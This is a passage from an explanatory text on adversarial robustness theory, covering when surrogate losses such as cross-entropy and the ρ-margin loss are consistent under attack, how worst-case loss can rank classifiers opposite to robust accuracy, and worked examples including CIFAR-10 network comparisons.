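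The four-point example has no density, but it shows how uniqueness can fail. Its two best regions are [5.5, 6.5] and [0.5, 1.5] ∪ [5.5, 6.5]. The region {0.5} ∪ [5.5, 6.5] lies between them, but its error is 0.5 instead of 0.25, because the attacker can move the negative input at 0 onto the point 0.5 and leave the positive input at 1 outside the region.

An equivalent condition is that a suitable best attack leaves no mass at points where both labels are equally likely. Two equally common Gaussian classes on a line with means −1 and 1 and the same variance satisfy this condition exactly when the attack budget ε is less than 1. When ε ≥ 1, the attacker can make the classes identical, so labelling everything positive is as good as labelling everything negative. If the means are equal and the variances differ, the condition holds for every budget.

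Frank describes failures of consistency as rather atypical for data with a density. But uniqueness fails at every positive budget for at least one distribution, even though the best region without an attacker is unique. Frank also notes that no general method exists for checking the condition in more than one dimension.

Meunier and colleagues prove that if the lowest adversarial error is zero, every loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent under attack. This holds in any number of dimensions and does not require the data distribution to have a density. For cross-entropy, it follows from the bound at the start of this section, because the lowest worst-case loss is then zero and the adversarial error approaches zero as the loss does. Bhagoji and colleagues found the image classes they studied to be well separated in the ℓ∞ norm. If the classes are more than 2ε apart,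 the lowest adversarial error is zero, so the inconsistency of cross-entropy cannot explain why networks trained on these images still make many errors under attack.

### Ranking two classifiers

Consistency concerns classifiers that approach the lowest possible surrogate risk, so we can't use it to infer which of two imperfect classifiers makes fewer errors. For example, halving all of a network's scores changes its cross-entropy but not its predictions.

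Le and colleagues determine which losses always rank classifiers correctly. They require the worst-case loss and the worst-case error to give the same order for every pair of classifiers, every finite dataset (with any weights) and every positive budget. For every Wasserstein order p from 1 to ∞, this holds if and only if

ℓ(y, s) = b_y + a · (1 if the scores s give an error on label y, otherwise 0)

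with a > 0. The offset b_y may depend on the true label. It does not affect the ranking because the attacker cannot change the label proportions.

To see why all correct answers must have the same loss, suppose a confident correct answer has a loss of 0.1, a hesitant correct answer 0.6 and an error 0.9. A classifier that is confidently right on half the data and wrong on the other half has a mean loss of 0.5. A classifier that is hesitantly right on all the data has a mean loss of 0.6, so the loss ranks it below the first, even though it makes no errors. Similar comparisons show that all errors on one label must have the same loss, and that the difference in loss between an error and a correct answer must be the same for every label.

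The same argument works under attack if the data points are far apart and the scores are constant around each one. A W∞ attack then leaves the scores unchanged, and an attack of finite order can move only a tiny share of the mass far enough to change its scores.

No continuous loss has the required form, so the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid do not always rank classifiers correctly, even though they are consistent under attack.

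### A lower loss with almost no robust accuracy

A classifier with a worst-case error arbitrarily close to 1 can have a lower worst-case loss than a classifier with no worst-case errors. Le and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, for every order p and every positive budget, there is a dataset on which this happens when the loss function meets two conditions. The first is that the lowest loss on a correct answer is below the lowest loss on an error. The second is that some correct answers have losses at least as high as, or arbitrarily close to, that lowest error loss. Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the DLR loss meet both conditions.

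Under W∞, the construction needs only two inputs with the same label, one at 0 with 99% of the mass and one at 3ε with 1%. Write the score as the amount by which the true label leads its rival, and compare two classifiers:

- The hesitant classifier has a constant score of 0.01. It is always right, and moving an input changes nothing. Its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.688.
- The confident classifier has a score of 5 everywhere except at the point ε, where the score is −0.001. The attacker can move the input at 0 to this point, but the input at 3ε is too far away. The worst-case error is 0.99, and the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.99 × 0.6936 + 0.01 × 0.0067 = 0.687.

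The confident classifier has the lower loss but only 1% robust accuracy. For finite p, if all the mass starts at 0 and the error point is ε/0.99^(1/p) away, the attacker can move at most 99% of the mass there.

With more labels, the difference in loss can be much larger. If a classifier gives ten labels almost equal probabilities, with the true one slightly ahead, it is right but has a cross-entropy of nearly ln 10 = 2.30. If it instead splits almost all the probability between the true label and one wrong label, with the wrong one slightly ahead, it makes an error but has a cross-entropy of about 0.69.

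This theorem also applies to the ρ-margin loss, without contradicting its consistency. In the two-input example with ρ = 1, a constant score of 1 gives zero loss and no errors. The hesitant and confident classifiers both have losses near 1, and consistency guarantees nothing about classifiers this far from the minimum.

### Reversals between CIFAR-10 networks

Le and colleagues also looked for reversals among trained networks. They compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from the fifth section with eight other networks, using the candidate points from their new search. For each network, they distributed the mass among the same candidates twice, once to maximize the error and once to maximize the cross-entropy.

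On the full test set, one of the eight networks had higher accuracy under attack than the ResNet-18 but also higher worst-case cross-entropy, for p = 1, 2 and ∞. Someone choosing between the two by worst-case loss would have picked the one that was less accurate under attack.

They then constructed an extreme reversal for each of the eight pairs, using a dataset of one unmodified test image. One network misclassified the image but had a lower cross-entropy than the other, which classified the image and all its candidate perturbations correctly. This can happen if the first network gives the true label a probability of 45% and a wrong label 55%, for a loss of 0.80, while the second gives the true label 30% and spreads the rest thinly over nine wrong labels, for a loss of 1.20. In every pair, the clean image had the highest cross-entropy among the candidates, so leaving it unchanged was an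 optimal attack for both measures.

The single images were selected to produce a reversal, so they show that reversals can occur in real networks but not how often they do. The full-test-set result is more relevant to practice, but it depends on candidates from a search for nearby errors. Points farther inside the error region may have a much higher cross-entropy, and including them could change the order of the losses.

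### What to use for training and for selection

The ranking theorems support selecting a finished model or training checkpoint by its robust accuracy under a strong attack rather than by its worst-case cross-entropy. The attack should also search for errors. With the probabilities in the last example, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy would select a correctly classified point with a loss of 1.20 over an error with a loss of 0.80. Le and colleagues cite a 2024 result that such an attack can miss an error even when an allowed perturbation produces one.

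For training, cross-entropy is a reasonable choice when the best attack leaves little data at points where both labels are equally likely. If it leaves a lot, a loss such as the ρ-margin loss has better theoretical support but is harder to optimize. Neither choice is guaranteed to work for a particular network, because consistency assumes that the learner can choose any measurable function. Le and colleagues cite a 2012 result showing that when the learner is limited to linear classifiers, the one with the lowest convex surrogate risk can be wrong almost everywhere while another is right almost everywhere, even without an attacker.
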